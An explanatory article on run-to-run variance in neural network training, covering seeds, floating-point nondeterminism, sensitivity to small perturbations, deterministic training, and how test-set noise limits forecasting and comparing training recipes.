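# Run-to-run variance in neural network training and the limit it sets on predicting results

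## What differs between two runs of the same training recipe

Because training a neural network involves chance, an engineer who trains the same network twice, on the same data and with the same settings, gets two models that have different weights, answer some questions differently and usually get slightly different scores. Researchers call the spread of results over such repeats run-to-run variance. It makes training methods harder to compare and limits how accurately anyone can predict the result of a single run.

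### A training run

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A training run usually starts from random weights. At each step, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the weights would reduce the error fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in that direction. The language models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained for *PolyPythias* were fairly small, with 14 million to 410 million weights, but each run still took 143,000 steps, with about two million tokens in every batch.

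Developers usually track a run by its validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text it did not see in training. The loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 3.000 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 5%, as a geometric average over the text. Developers also report benchmark scores, such as the share of a fixed set of multiple-choice science questions that the model answers correctly.

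Language models usually go through several stages of training. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathers public logs of all these stages. Its examples include a pretraining run over 30.8 billion tokens, the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model in three passes over its data, and 430 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with the average reward logged.

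### Recipe, seed and nondeterminism

A recipe specifies everything about a training run except its randomness: the network architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the settings and the length of training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) uses "training configuration" in the same sense, to include everything but the random seed.

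The seed is the number from which a random number generator, an ordinary program, computes a long, random-looking sequence of numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so it fixes every choice that depends on that sequence. In pretraining, these choices are mainly the initialization (the random values of the weights before training) and the data order (the order in which the network sees the training examples). Some researchers give each its own seed, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), so they can vary one while holding the other fixed. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, the software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

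Other kinds of training involve other random choices. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, but a common method, LoRA, adds small new matrices to the model and trains only those. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the seed sets the starting values of one such matrix and the shuffling of the data. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), where agents learn to navigate small maps by reinforcement learning, the seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random sampling of actions. An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so agents in two runs soon learn from different experience even on the same maps.

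Two runs with the same recipe and the same seed often differ, and these remaining differences are called nondeterminism. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic of training, add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Because the hardware rounds intermediate sums, a different order can give a slightly different total. *The FID Lottery* (2026) isolates this effect by training an image generator 24 times with the same initialization, data order and training noise, each time on several GPUs at once. The image-quality scores still differed, but their spread was only about a tenth of that seen when all the random choices varied.

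A recipe therefore determines a distribution of results, from which each run is one draw. Jordan trained one image classifier 60,000 times and plotted the distribution of its accuracies. The centre of such a distribution is the recipe's mean. Its width is the seed standard deviation, written σ, which is the standard deviation of a result across runs that differ only in their randomness. Van der Wal and colleagues use σ to express how stable pretraining is. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) before computing σ, so that short-lived fluctuations within a run inflate the estimate less.

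The standard deviation across runs (σ) applies only to the recipe and measure it was computed for. The same runs can have similar validation losses but very different scores on a small benchmark.

### How the error of a forecast splits in two

Suppose that a forecaster knows the recipe and has no information about how the randomness will turn out. Let Y be the result of the run, μ the recipe's mean over all the runs it could produce, and f the forecast. The error of the forecast is then a sum of two parts:

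Y − f = (Y − μ) + (μ − f)

The part Y − μ is the luck of this particular run, and μ − f is the forecaster's mistake about the recipe. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(Y − μ)(μ − f). Over many runs the cross term averages to zero, because μ − f is the same number every time while Y − μ averages to zero by the definition of a mean. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + (μ − f)²

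Suppose a recipe has a mean validation loss of 3.000 and a σ of 0.003. That σ is realistic for a small model: *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) gives a loss of 2.6283 ± 0.0033 over five initializations of a model with 5.5 million weights. A forecast of 3.002 misses the mean by 0.002, so its expected squared error on a single run is 0.000009 + 0.000004 = 0.000013. Its typical error is the square root of that, 0.0036. A forecast of exactly the mean, 3.000, still has a typical error of 0.003. This is the noise floor, the smallest typical error a forecast of a single run can have when the forecaster knows the recipe but not how the randomness turns out.

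The squares of the two parts of the error add, so the larger part accounts for most of the total. The forecaster who moves from 3.002 to the exact mean removes all error about the recipe but reduces the typical error by only 17%. Someone who forecasts 3.020 has a typical error of 0.0202, nearly all of it from misjudging the recipe, and would gain almost nothing if the randomness went away. Run-to-run variance is therefore the main source of error only in forecasts that are already very good.

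The floor depends on how one scores errors. With absolute instead of squared errors, and results that follow a bell curve, a perfect forecaster's average error is about 0.8σ, or 0.0024 in the example. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate a floor for a scaled absolute error in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. They repeat a sample of experiments with new seeds and compute the error of a hypothetical oracle that always predicts the true mean score.

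The formula for squared error doesn't assume a bell curve, so it also holds for a bimodal outcome, where results fall into two separate clusters, but there the mean can mislead. Suppose a fine-tuning recipe reaches an accuracy of 0.9 with half of all seeds and 0.1 with the other half. Its mean is 0.5 and its σ is 0.4. A forecast of 0.5 has the lowest expected squared error, but no run will ever get that score. A forecast that gives a probability for each cluster would be far more useful.

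The floor also depends on what the forecaster has seen. Zhao and colleagues give their forecasters the first 20% of a run's curve along with its settings and code. An early curve may show some of the effect of chance on the run, so the relevant variance is what remains among runs of the recipe with the same early curve. On average, this variance cannot exceed σ², and it may be much smaller.

### A single run, an average, or a winner

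A claim to predict training results can refer to different quantities, and the noise floor does not apply to all of them.

Much current work uses the result of a single run as its target. Zhao and colleagues score forecasts against individual logged runs. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose changes to training recipes. They define the gain from a change as the loss of a reference recipe minus the loss of the run that includes the change. Such targets include random variation between runs, so a forecast made from the recipe alone will have a typical error of at least σ, however well the forecaster understands training.

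A forecaster might instead predict μ, the recipe's average over seeds. Because μ is a fixed number, randomness sets no lower limit on the error, and a forecast of 3.000 in the example would be exactly right. But the forecast is hard to check, because nobody observes μ directly. The average of n runs scatters around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is 0.001 for nine runs and a σ of 0.003. With nine runs, a team can begin to distinguish a forecast of 3.002 from one of 3.000, which it can hardly do with a single run.

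Researchers often need to know only which of two recipes is better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* poses this question for 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, where the better idea is the one that does better on a set of benchmarks. If "better" refers to the two recipes' mean results, and these differ, a perfect forecaster is right every time. But someone who runs each recipe once and picks the one with the lower loss may pick the worse recipe. The difference in loss between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 0.0042 in the example. If the mean losses are 3.000 and 3.002 and the results follow a bell curve, the better recipe wins only about 68% of the time, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge of both recipes would appear to be wrong in almost a third of comparisons. If the means are 0.010 apart, the better recipe wins 99%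 of the time.

This mistake is easy to make. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that its researchers had judged recipe B worse than recipe A by comparing one score from each. They had assumed, without testing it, that a second run of A would give the same score.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how an idea would change a score. Many of the ideas had very small effects, and Bansal and colleagues note that the sign of such an effect may depend on how the data is split into training and test sets. Every model predicted the direction correctly more often when these ideas were left out. Chance is probably part of the reason, although small effects are also harder to foresee. Zhao and colleagues trained their own set of runs, and two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus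 5, ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly when given a description of the code change that separated them. The gaps between these runs were presumably large compared with the noise, since a perfect record would be very unlikely if luck had decided many of the pairs.

### Why forecast a training run

Interest in such forecasts comes largely from a question about the pace of AI research. If AI systems take over much of that research and think far faster than experiments run, they will spend most of their time waiting for results unless they can predict some of them and skip those experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measure prediction because a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result need not run it, and can save the computing time for experiments whose outcome is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a broader view in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design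 and run experiments?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online supplement to their 2025 book. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait, but they expect more and better thinking to replace many tests, since earlier observations often already contain the answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *From AGI to ASI*. They expect that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, though they think this applies less to purely digital experiments than to physical ones.

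Some researchers already use predictions because experiments are so expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that testing every proposal in a typical training setup for their system would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and more than $16 million. They run only some of the proposals and use a language model to predict most of the gains. Bansal and colleagues, however, conclude that predictions can help researchers decide which ideas to run first but cannot yet replace the runs.

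Better thinking about a recipe reduces only one part of the forecast error, the distance between the forecast and the mean result across runs. To predict how far a single run will fall from that mean, the forecaster would also have to know the seed and work through the arithmetic of training, which amounts to doing the run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers do a network's mathematics in their heads, and dismisses it as infeasible in practice. These researchers would also have to reproduce the rounding errors of a particular set of machines. A lab that only wants to know which recipe has the better mean doesn't need to predict individual runs, so a good enough forecast could in principle replace the run.

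## How random choices and rounding errors produce different models

The random choices in a training run change the weights far more than hardware rounding errors do. A new initialization replaces nearly every weight, while a rounding error may change the last digit of a few weights. Both lead to different models, because even a tiny difference between two runs grows early in training, and the runs end with clearly different weights.

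### Initialization and data order

*Pre-training under infinite compute* measures how much the initialization and the data order each matter in a language model with 300 million weights, trained for 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text. The two had separate seeds and were the only sources of randomness. The team trained five models with both changed, five with only the initialization changed and five with only the data order changed. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 with both varied, 0.0076 with initialization alone and 0.0072 with data order alone.

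If the two sources contributed independent errors that simply added up, their variances would add too. The σ with both varied would then be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105, over a quarter more than the team measured. To see how the total can fall short, write the loss of a run as

loss = μ + A + B + C

Here A depends only on the initialization, B only on the data order, and C on the combination of the two. An initialization with a good A does better than average under most data orders. A good C is luck that an initialization has with one particular data order and loses with another. Changing only the initialization changes A and C, and changing only the data order changes B and C. Adding the two single-source variances therefore counts the variance of C twice, and the excess over the measured total is an estimate of that variance:

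0.0076² + 0.0072² − 0.0082² ≈ 0.000042

That is about 63% of the total variance of 0.000067. On these figures, few initializations are good across data orders, and most of the variation between runs comes from the particular combination of initialization and data order. This is to be expected if any early change sends the whole run along a new path. A new initialization already does that, so changing the data order as well adds little variation.

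However, five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95% interval around 0.0082 is about 0.005 to 0.024. That interval includes 0.0105, so the experiment does not rule out simple addition.

The same team also combined its models into ensembles by averaging their outputs, which helps when the models make different mistakes. Varying only the initialization, or only the data order, gave most of the improvement that varying both gave, so either source alone produces models that behave differently. Varying data order helped slightly more than varying initialization, although it had given a slightly smaller σ.

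Other experiments rank the sources differently. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, a blog post about a model with 163 million weights, separates the effect of the initial weights from that of randomness during training. The randomness during training came mainly from dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's internal signals (10% here) each time the network processes a batch. Three runs with different initial weights had losses of 3.664, 3.674 and 3.681. Three runs with the same initial weights but different randomness during training had losses of 3.681, 3.681 and 3.692. Thomas reports standard deviations of 0.0121 and 0.0087, but the calculation omits a division by the number of runs, and the losses give a σ of 0.0085 and 0.0061.

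Thomas concludes that the initial weights matter a good deal and the later randomness much less, but three runs per group are too few to support that ranking. When Thomas changed both sources, three runs had a σ of 0.019, much more than the 0.0105 that the two separate figures would give if they added. The total was less than the sum in the 300-million-weight experiment and more than the sum here, so chance probably explains much of the discrepancy in such small samples. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, attributes benchmark swings of 2–4% among models with 1.3 billion weights to initialization, data shuffling or both.

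Using the same seed also does not guarantee that two training recipes get the same random choices. If a change to the recipe makes the program draw more random numbers at the start, every later draw shifts. For example, Thomas tested adding extra weights, called biases, to the model's attention layers. This also changed the other initial weights and the later dropout, although the seed was 42 both times.

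### How the order of addition changes a sum

Computers do most of the arithmetic of training in floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, which is about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. The number 100,000,001 does not exist there, and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

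(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The hardware has followed its rules in both cases.

A GPU can add a long list of numbers by splitting it among many threads and then combining their partial sums, a method called parallel reduction. The list 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1 has a true sum of 2, but adding it from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 1. Adding the first two numbers and the last two separately, then combining the sums, gives 0. Pairing the first number with the third and the second with the fourth gives 2.

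The numbers in a real gradient seldom cancel so drastically, so a new order usually changes only the last digits of the sum. But language models often train partly in 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely. One of them, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 256 in it gives 256. The models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* stored their weights in 32 bits and did most computations in bfloat16. Hardware typically keeps the running total of a long sum in 32 bits and rounds it to 16 at the end, which reduces the rounding error but doesn't eliminate it.

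Several things can change the order of the additions between runs that share a recipe and a seed:

- **Timing.** In some programs each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Which thread finishes first can vary from run to run on the same machine.
- **Kernel selection.** A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Software libraries contain several kernels for the same operation, which split the sums differently. Some libraries time the candidates when training starts and keep the fastest, and when two are about equally fast the choice can vary.
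- **The number of devices.** Eight GPUs that share a batch of 512 examples each add up the gradients of 64 examples before combining them. Sixteen GPUs each add up 32. The partial sums differ, and so does the rounding. A cluster that loses a machine and carries on with fewer changes its arithmetic in the middle of a run.
- **Chip and software versions.** A newer GPU or library may come with different kernels.

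A defective chip occasionally returns a wrong number without reporting an error, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong number can be off by far more than any rounding error, and a second run on healthy hardware will not reproduce it.

### Reruns with the same seed

Whether a rerun repeats exactly depends on the job. Thomas trained the baseline model a second time, with the same seed, on a different rented machine more than a month after the first run. Each run used eight GPUs and 3.26 billion tokens. The losses matched to all six decimal places, at 3.691526, and the two weight files were identical bit for bit. Thomas had expected the results to be close but not identical, because runs in an earlier project, which fine-tuned a different model, repeated only with special settings.

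Li, Fan and Li (2026) trained eight of their models a second time with the same recipe and nominally the same seed, but the results did not repeat exactly. Their paper, *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, proposes two optimizers, Muon-NSR and Muon-VS, as improvements on an existing one called Muon. The table gives the validation losses.

| Model | Optimizer | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
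| Llama, 210M weights | Muon-NSR | 3.0320 | 3.0328 | 0.0008 |
| Llama, 210M weights | Muon-VS | 3.0338 | 3.0328 | 0.0010 |
| Llama, 720M weights | Muon-NSR | 2.7916 | 2.7945 | 0.0029 |
| Llama, 720M weights | Muon-VS | 2.7929 | 2.7927 | 0.0002 |
| GPT-2, 125M weights | Muon-NSR | 2.9508 | 2.9502 | 0.0006 |
| GPT-2, 125M weights | Muon-VS | 2.9543 | 2.9550 | 0.0007 |
| GPT-2, 355M weights | Muon-NSR | 2.7404 | 2.7393 | 0.0011 |
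| GPT-2, 355M weights | Muon-VS | 2.7418 | 2.7417 | 0.0001 |

Parallel arithmetic on the eight GPUs is the most likely cause, although any random choice that the seed doesn't control would have the same effect. The differences between runs are small, at most 0.0029, but so are the gaps between the two optimizers. On the 720-million-weight model, Muon-NSR beat Muon-VS by 0.0013 in the first pair of runs and lost to it by 0.0018 in the second. On the 210-million-weight model, a lead of 0.0018 became a tie. Both optimizers still beat the original Muon in the reruns, which had losses of 2.7999 and 3.0424 on these two models, respectively.

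If all eight pairs had the same underlying spread, its standard deviation would be about 0.0009, mostly because of the one large difference. This is roughly a tenth of the seed σ in the 300-million-weight experiment, but the comparison means little because the models, data and training length all differ. The image generator in *The FID Lottery* gave a similar ratio with a single recipe.

Earlier work on image classifiers reported larger effects. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham et al., 2020) found accuracy differences of up to 2.9% between runs with every seed fixed. That figure is the largest gap among many runs, which is always wider than their standard deviation. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang et al., 2022) found that the choice of hardware and software had little effect on overall accuracy but a much larger effect on accuracy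 for some parts of the test data. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same overall accuracy but fail on different examples.

### How training amplifies a small difference

Ordinary runs are a poor place to study how a rounding error grows, because new errors arrive at every step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all the randomness and then put back one small change at a time. Most of their experiments use ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They call the procedure spawn-and-perturb, and it has five steps:

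1. Choose the starting weights, either random ones or those of a pretrained network.
2. Train the network up to a chosen step.
3. Make two copies and slightly change the weights of one. The change is either random noise or the gradient from one extra batch, scaled to a chosen size relative to the initial weights.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, with the same random shifts and flips of the images and with arithmetic that repeats exactly.
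5. Measure how far apart the two networks have ended.

When Kwok and colleagues left out the change in step 3, the two copies finished identical. When the change is made, any difference at the end therefore comes from that change alone.

Distance between the weights is an imperfect measure of the outcome, since networks with different weights can compute almost the same thing. The main measure in the study is the loss barrier. Call the weights of the two finished networks θ and θ′, and mix them in the proportions α and 1 − α. The barrier is the largest value, over all mixtures, of

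loss(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [α · loss(θ) + (1 − α) · loss(θ′)]

The barrier between two trained networks is how much worse a mixture of their weights performs than the networks themselves. If both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, called a basin, mixtures perform about as well as the networks and the barrier is close to zero. A high barrier means that the networks ended in different basins.

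Changes at the very start of training reliably led to high barriers. Changing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size was enough, and so was a change of that scale to a single weight out of about a million. Kwok and colleagues note that the single-weight change is well below hardware noise. Rounding errors in the first few steps should therefore be enough to send a run into a different basin.

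The evidence suggests that the two networks had learned different functions, rather than the same function with their neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, moves the network's weights without changing its output. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to rearrange one network to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. A better matching algorithm might still reduce them, but the networks' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barrier was higher. Averaging the outputs of two ResNet-20 copies also helped more when those responses were less alike.

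Under the standard settings, the changed copies had a mean test accuracy of 89%, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero at two decimals. A run can end in a different basin and still get nearly the same score.

Sensitivity falls quickly as training goes on. The same small changes caused much lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. After the halfway point, only a change of 10% of the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. Barriers were also lower with a wider network that had fewer layers, or with a longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the training program gradually increases the size of its steps. Combining the two lowered barriers further but did not remove the sensitivity at initialization. According to the study's main text, larger batches increase stability and weight decay (a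 steady shrinking of the weights) reduces it, but the appendix gives the opposite effect for both.

The name of the study comes from chaos theory, where a small error typically grows exponentially. A simple calculation suggests that training should behave in the same way. Each step subtracts the gradient times a step size η, so a small gap d between two runs becomes approximately

d_next = (I − ηH) d

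after one step, where I is the identity matrix and H describes the curvature of the loss. Wherever the factor in brackets stretches the gap, it does so again at the next step. A gap that grew by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, and halving the initial error would delay the growth by only 70 steps.

In the measurements, however, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and the curves for small and large initial changes were almost indistinguishable. The gaps from small changes must therefore grow very fast at first to catch up with those from large changes, but this growth does not continue at a steady rate. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Reducing rounding errors will probably not make runs much more repeatable unless the errors are eliminated.

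Summers and Dinneen had reported the basic effect four years earlier, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). They changed a single bit in a network's initial weights, the smallest change a computer can store, and the trained models had very different weights. They also varied the initialization, the data order and other sources of randomness one at a time, and each produced about the same variability between models. They explain that training itself is unstable, so almost any disturbance has the full effect. This is consistent with the 300-million-weight experiment, where the effects of the two sources did not add together, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites their work for the same conclusion.

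If changing one bit affects results as much as a new seed does, reruns with the same seed should spread almost as widely as runs with new seeds. But *The FID Lottery* found that nondeterminism has only a small effect. One possible reason is that a shared initialization and data order can keep the scores of two runs close even when the runs end in different basins. Another is that recipes differ in how soon they become stable, and a recipe that stabilizes within its first few steps leaves rounding errors little time to grow. Until someone measures both effects on a large language model, it is unsafe to assume either that same-seed noise is negligible or that it equals the full σ.

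### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning usually begins after the most sensitive phase of training is over. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on a collection of photographs in 100 classes and then fine-tuned it on the ten-class collection. Changing the weights at the start of fine-tuning by up to 1% of the size of the initial weights left barriers of 0.00. The same network trained from random weights had much higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues describe pretrained networks as orders of magnitude more stable.

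Stable here means that the copies stay in the same basin, even though their weights move apart. After a change of 0.001%, the two fine-tuned networks ended 39.4 apart in weight space, and after a change a thousand times larger they ended 40.4 apart. The distance hardly depended on the size of the change, and only the barrier showed that the two networks were still in the same basin.

More pretraining does not always bring more stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, which involve judging whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They found the same trend when they took versions of OLMo, a newer model with about a billion weights, pretrained on between 4 billion and 3 trillion tokens,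 and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Among four image models of a different design, the one with an extra round of training before the experiment had barriers about ten times as high as those of its closest counterpart.

Kwok and colleagues suspect that very long pretraining fits a network so closely to its original data that it becomes more sensitive to later disturbances. They did not test this, and each of their fine-tuning results is an average of only two runs. The exceptions still matter because the models that labs fine-tune today have had very long pretraining, so it isn't safe to assume that fine-tuning one of them twice will give the same result.

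### Deterministic training

A team can make training fully deterministic, so that the same recipe and seed give the same model bit for bit. It has to fix every random seed, use only kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, stop the software from choosing kernels by speed, and keep the same hardware, number of devices and software versions. In the fine-tuning project that Thomas mentions, this took three extra settings in PyTorch, the training library.

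The main drawback of deterministic training is that it can be slower, because a fixed order of operations can make threads wait for one another and can rule out the fastest kernels. Zhuang and colleagues found that it took up to 746% longer than ordinary training on one type of GPU, and up to 241% and 196% longer on two others, though the slowdown varied greatly between networks. Those GPUs are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the slowdown on current hardware. Thomas got an exact repeat with no slowdown. Most of the runs for *Pre-training under infinite compute* were also deterministic, on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. This was partly because the operator of shared machines can interrupt a job at any time, and a deterministic job can resume from a saved copy and produce the same result as an uninterrupted run. Exact repetition also helps engineers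 find faulty chips, since any mismatch between two runs then points to an error.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) addresses a related problem in models that are answering requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Common kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines sent the same prompt to a large open model 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26.

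Batch-invariant kernels matter for training mainly in reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the model's attempts and another computes the weight updates. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the updates are computed from probabilities that differ from those used to generate it. Thinking Machines showed that the two programs can be made to agree exactly. The kernels do not fix the order in which GPUs combine their gradients, and the choice of seed remains arbitrary.

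Determinism makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make the result easier to predict before the first run. After running seed 42 once, Thomas could have forecast the loss of a repeat run to six decimal places. Changing the seed to 22 gave a loss of 3.673453, a drop of 0.018, and the earlier result gave no indication of this number. With exact arithmetic, that loss was fixed before the run began, but the noise floor was still σ for a forecaster who had not done the computation.

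There is also no obvious way to predict a run's result with less computation than the run itself. Simulating it with coarser arithmetic introduces errors from the first step, and such errors can send the run into a different basin. A smaller network has a different set of weights, so it cannot reproduce the run either. Both kinds of simulation can still help estimate the recipe's mean result, which does not depend on following one particular path.

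A more promising approach would be to run the opening phase exactly and approximate the rest. In the ResNet-20 experiments, sensitivity had already fallen sharply after 0.5% of training, so a small part of the computation might determine which basin the run ends in. That would help predict the final loss only if the basin also determined how much that loss differs from the recipe's mean. Copies in different basins had nearly identical accuracies, which suggests that the link is weak, at least for that small classifier.

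## Separating test-set noise from real differences in model quality

Two networks can classify many test images differently and still have almost the same accuracy. Jordan trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 5.19% of the test images on average. That is about 519 images in a test set of 10,000, yet the accuracies of such networks usually differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images. The other disagreements mostly cancel out because each network is right on some images that the other gets wrong. The 20-image difference could mean that one network is better, or it could be due only to which images happened to be in the test set.

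Test-set variance is the variance in scores across training runs on one fixed, finite test set. Distribution-wise variance is the variance those scores would have if each model were tested on unlimited data of the same kind. A seed that happens to raise the score only on that test set adds to test-set variance but not to distribution-wise variance.

### Lucky seeds on a split test set

Jordan's main experiment trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the ten-class photograph collection that Kwok and colleagues also used. It included 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths, measured in epochs (passes through the training images). At zero epochs, the network still has its random initial weights, so its predictions are no better than chance.

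| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%, or over 10% fewer errors than average. For most of CIFAR-10's history, the two leading methods differed by less than one percentage point, so researchers could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

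To find out whether a lucky run also does better on new images, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and compared each run's scores on them. A seed that produces a better model should do well on both halves. The two scores were correlated after short training, but after 64 epochs the correlation had almost disappeared. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, compared with an estimated 0.27 points on the first half, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. Training this classifier many times and keeping the best run would therefore raise the reported score without improving the model.

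### Nearly independent errors

The luck does not carry over because a run's errors on different images are almost independent. Of the 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

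A test score then behaves like the average of many separate coin flips, one for each image, with a differently weighted coin each time. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get image i wrong. The variance of a single flip is ε_i(1 − ε_i), and the variance of the average over n images is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

For the 64-epoch runs, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The more familiar binomial formula for the variance, p(1 − p)/n with p as the average accuracy, gives a standard deviation of 0.23 points because it treats all images as equally hard. Most images are easy enough that nearly every run gets them right, and those images add almost nothing to the variance.

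After 4 epochs of training, the independent-error formula gives 0.22 points, far below the measured 0.56, so the runs must differ in some way that affects many images at once.

Jordan also repeated the experiments of Summers and Dinneen and found that a single source of randomness produces about as much variation as all sources combined only in long runs. After 64 epochs, varying only the initialization gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when every source was varied. After a single epoch, any one source gave 25–40% less variation than all of them together, and in short runs a tiny change to one weight altered fewer predictions than a new seed did. Training length may partly explain why *The FID Lottery* found only a small effect from rounding errors.

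### Estimating the real differences

If some runs really are better than others, their errors on different images must be correlated, since a better network is less likely than average to fail on a typical image. Jordan proves that the distribution-wise variance is exactly the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly drawn examples. The variance of a test score contains these covariances plus the separate variance of each example. Subtracting the separate variances leaves an estimate of the real differences:

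distribution-wise variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of test-set error − (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)]

The factor n/(n − 1) is a small correction that makes the estimate unbiased. For the 64-epoch runs, the rounded figures give a distribution-wise standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points, and Jordan reports 0.033. For the 4-epoch runs it is 0.52 points, so almost all of the 0.56-point standard deviation on the test set reflects real differences between models. Training for 64 epochs instead of 4 reduced the distribution-wise variance about 248-fold, to a twentieth of the 64-epoch runs' test-set variance.

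Once this classifier is fully trained, the noise floor is therefore 0.149 points for its score on these 10,000 images but only 0.033 points for the accuracy it would have on unlimited images.

The estimate takes many runs when the real differences are small, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If test scores follow a bell curve, their estimated variance has a standard error of 47% with ten runs, while the real differences make up only about 5% of that variance. Reducing the standard error to 2.5% would take about 3,200 runs. Ten runs are enough to detect real differences as large as those between the 4-epoch runs, but too few to measure those that remain after 64 epochs.

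### Predicting the noise from the error rate

For problems with two classes, one can calculate the test-set noise without repeating the training. The calculation relies on class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose many training runs each classify a large set of pictures as cat or not cat. The training procedure has this property if, among the pictures that 30% of the runs label as cats, about 30% really show cats, and if the same holds for every other percentage.

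Let q be the share of runs that label a picture a cat. With calibration, a randomly chosen run wrongly says cat with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly says not cat with the same probability. Its error rate on such pictures is therefore 2q(1 − q). Whichever answer is correct, the variance across runs of the error on one picture is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. Averaging over a test set of n pictures gives

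test-set variance ≈ error rate / 2n

With a 10% error rate and 10,000 test examples, the variance from test-set noise is 0.10/20,000 = 0.000005, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation would be 0.71 points. Any distribution-wise variance adds to the variance from test-set noise.

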